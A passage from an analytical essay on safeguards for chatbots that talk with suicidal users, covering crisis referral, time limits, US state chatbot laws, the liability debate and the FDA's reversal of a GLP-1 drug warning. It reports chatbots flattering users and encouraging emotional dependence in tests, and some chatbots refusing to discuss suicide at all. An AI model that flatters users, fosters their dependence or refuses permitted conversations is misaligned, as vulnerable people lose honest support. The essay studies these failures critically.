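| Age-specific settings | Minors, and adults mistaken for them | Less privacy, and worse help for some adults |
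| Crisis referral | Users who mention suicide | Irritation, and perhaps less openness next time |
| Human contact | Users who seem to be in danger | Alarmed parents or an unwanted police visit |
| Public warning | Everyone, including non-users | Some people avoid a product that would help them |
| Refusal to discuss suicide | Users who mention suicide | Some have nobody else to tell |

Withdrawing a model because its replies are dangerous may distress users who are attached to it, as the Reddit posts about lost companions suggest. The replacement may also be no better, as the results for newer versions suggest. If the fault is specific, such as flattery, retraining the model and releasing the new version to users in random order would be less disruptive and would show whether the change worked.

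There is some evidence for limiting long sessions. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and 18 contained at least one violation, most often flattery or encouragement of emotional dependence. But the testers were trying to provoke these failures and used only one small model. They also labelled whole conversations, so we can't tell from the results when the violations started or where to set a limit. A reminder every three hours, which several states require, would reach few people, since hardly any teenagers use ChatGPT that long without a break.

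The case for age-specific settings comes mostly from antidepressants, whose effect on suicidality changed with age. Nobody has shown the same for chatbots.

Crisis referral is easy to provide and already nearly universal, but it is weak on its own. Nepal and colleagues cite evidence that only a minority of people call a crisis line when a search engine shows them one. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes but, on average, have not changed behaviour. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a training scheme called Question, Persuade, Refer, which teaches ordinary people to ask directly about suicide and persuade the person to accept help before referring them. A chatbot could do something similar by asking why someone doesn't want to call and, if they fear the police, suggesting they talk to a friend instead.

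Human contact could help people when a helpline number doesn't. The woman in Chatterjee's report who confided only in ChatGPT had people close to her who might have helped if they had known. But if people expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop confiding in it. Emergency intervention can also harm people, especially members of minority groups at higher risk of police violence. It therefore makes sense to ask the user's permission before contacting anyone, unless the danger appears immediate.

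A public warning is the least targeted of these tools. After the warning on antidepressants, treatment declined, and there was little sign that doctors monitored their patients more closely. A warning about chatbots would be more useful if it named the model, the age group and the kind of use involved.

Making chatbots refuse to discuss suicide at all is the hardest option to justify. Cantor and colleagues note that refusal can do harm by leaving people without resources, and Rein and colleagues argue that tests should not reward it. Chatbots should refuse to give dangerous information, but they can still talk to the person who asked.

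### What the law requires

In the United States, states have made most of the rules. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026, and all twelve require companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services. New York's law was in effect by November 2025, when Governor Hochul reminded companies of it in a letter, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) sets out the main differences between three of the other states' laws.

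California has since gone further with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which is named after Adam Raine and which Governor Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

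| Law | Starts | Duties concerning suicide | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Crisis protocol | Apparently no annual report |
| California SB 243 | January 2026 | Crisis protocol, and evidence-based ways to measure suicidal ideation | From July 2027, a yearly count of referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | Detection, referral, and further help if the person is still suicidal | A yearly public count of referrals |
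| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Detection and referral, including for eating disorders | A count of referrals on the company's website |
| Adam's Law | Risk assessments from July 2027 | Time limits and parental alerts for minors | Risk assessments and independent audits |

These referral counts won't show whether a chatbot is dangerous, since they also rise with the number of users, the classifier's sensitivity and people's willingness to confide. They would be more useful if companies also had to report the number of different people referred and the total number of users, by age.

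None of these laws appears to require evidence about whether a chatbot causes suicidality. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the existing state laws focus on whether a safety mechanism exists. California requires companies to use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but a company can comply without comparing its users with anyone else.

Adam's Law comes closest. According to a digest published by CalMatters, a company must assess the risks to minors before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and summarise the results of "any evaluation" of each harm the law covers. This wording doesn't seem to require the company to run a trial. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) adds that the audit reports will be confidential, although the attorney general will publish an annual report on them from 2028. The California Legislature's analysis of the May version of the bill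 describes a public complaints system and researcher access to anonymised audit data. Both would help people investigate causation.

In June 2026, New York's lawmakers passed another bill that would keep minors away from features that simulate emotional relationships. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* says the governor has until the end of the year to decide on it. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, says it would also stop chatbots from encouraging children to keep conversations secret or avoid trusted adults. Unlike a count of referrals, that restriction addresses a plausible cause of harm.

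The FDA could require much stronger evidence, but only for some products. It considers a chatbot sold as psychotherapy to be a medical device, while wellness and entertainment apps fall outside its device rules. Worst Pills, Best Pills calls the distinction "increasingly uncertain". The agency's outside advisers discussed therapy chatbots at a meeting in November 2025, where Public Citizen asked for randomised trials.

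The following April, the American Medical Association was still asking Congress to require continuous safety monitoring and to make the FDA clarify which tools it should review, Healthcare Dive reports. Even good trials of a therapy app would reveal little about a teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework and ends up talking to it all night.

### The dispute over liability

Supporters of legal duties argue that companies won't do enough for safety while other people suffer the harm. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who co-wrote Adam's Law, said that chatbot companies design their products to create dependency and that "not a single one has been held accountable", according to the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026). Companies can also drop voluntary safeguards that reduce use. In April, a coalition led by the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, but OpenAI supported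 the final law.

Miers and Yeh argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that liability will make chatbots worse. No company can prevent every suicide, they say, so a company that can be sued over any conversation later linked to a death is legally safest if its chatbot repeats a helpline number or stops talking. This can shame people who wanted to be heard and frustrate those who already know about the helpline. They may then go somewhere that offers less support.

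Miers and Yeh suggest that lawmakers consider a shield like Section 230, the US law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* supports the idea, noting that a court ruling before Section 230 exposed websites that tried to moderate posts to more liability than those that did nothing. It also argues that courts probably can't tell which conversation caused a death, since about half of people who die by suicide denied suicidal intent to their doctors in the preceding weeks or months.

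Both articles cite a survey of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. These accounts deserve as much attention as accounts of deaths, and as much caution, because neither kind has a comparison group.

The articles overstate what California's SB 243 requires. The law requires a crisis protocol and lets people sue over violations, but it doesn't require a chatbot to end a conversation, nor does it make a company responsible for every later suicide. Companies face a separate risk from ordinary lawsuits, such as the Raine family's, and could still respond to those defensively.

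The prediction that chatbots will shut conversations down is also partly testable. Eight months after SB 243 took effect, Nepal and colleagues found that 14 of 17 chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies to someone who had declined help. These chatbots don't appear to be shutting conversations down, at least through the API. The refusals by Grok's app fit the prediction better, but they could have many causes. Comparing the consumer apps before and after the law took effect would be much more informative.

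Whether chatbots will discuss suicide depends a lot on what companies are liable for. Miers and Yeh are probably right that companies will avoid the subject if they are liable whenever a user dies. Companies have less reason to cut people off if they are liable only for failing to test a product or for ignoring a harm they found. Unconditional immunity would protect even a company that had never looked for harm.

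Liability can also discourage research, because a study that finds harm may become evidence against the company that paid for it. Confidential audits reduce that risk, but they prevent outsiders from checking the results. It might be better to protect companies from penalties for running a properly designed study, as long as they publish it and act on what it finds.

### How a warning can be withdrawn

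The GLP-1 weight-loss drugs show how a regulator can reverse a warning. Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound carried a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour from the time the FDA approved them for weight loss, which the agency based on reports about older weight-loss medicines. The diabetes versions had no such warning.

In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports about the GLP-1 drugs. Reuters had found 265 reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the agency's database since 2010, according to KSL's *FDA requests removal of suicide warnings from weight-loss drug labels*.

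The FDA's first review of the trials found no link, but individual trials had so few cases that the estimate was very uncertain. The agency published this preliminary result in January 2024 and kept investigating. It then pooled the 91 placebo-controlled trials and again found no increase in suicidality, or in anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis.

The FDA also used insurance claims to compare 1.16 million people with diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who had started a different kind of diabetes drug. Both groups had diabetes and were starting a new treatment, which reduces confounding by indication. After adjusting for other differences, it found no increase in intentional self-harm, either overall or among people who also had obesity.

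The two studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. People in trials may differ from ordinary patients. The insurance claims cover ordinary patients, but they are more open to confounding and miss suicidal thoughts and many acts of self-harm. The FDA's announcement gives no confidence intervals, though, so it doesn't show how large an increase the agency could rule out.

In January 2026, two and a half years after the investigation began, the FDA requested removal of the warning. A chatbot could go through several versions in that time, so companies should review a safeguard or warning at each major release as well as on a fixed date. They shouldn't keep a warning on new models indefinitely just because an older one was harmful, or drop it just because a model is new. Even though it requested the removal, the FDA still advises doctors to refer any patient who reports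 suicidal thoughts to a mental health professional.
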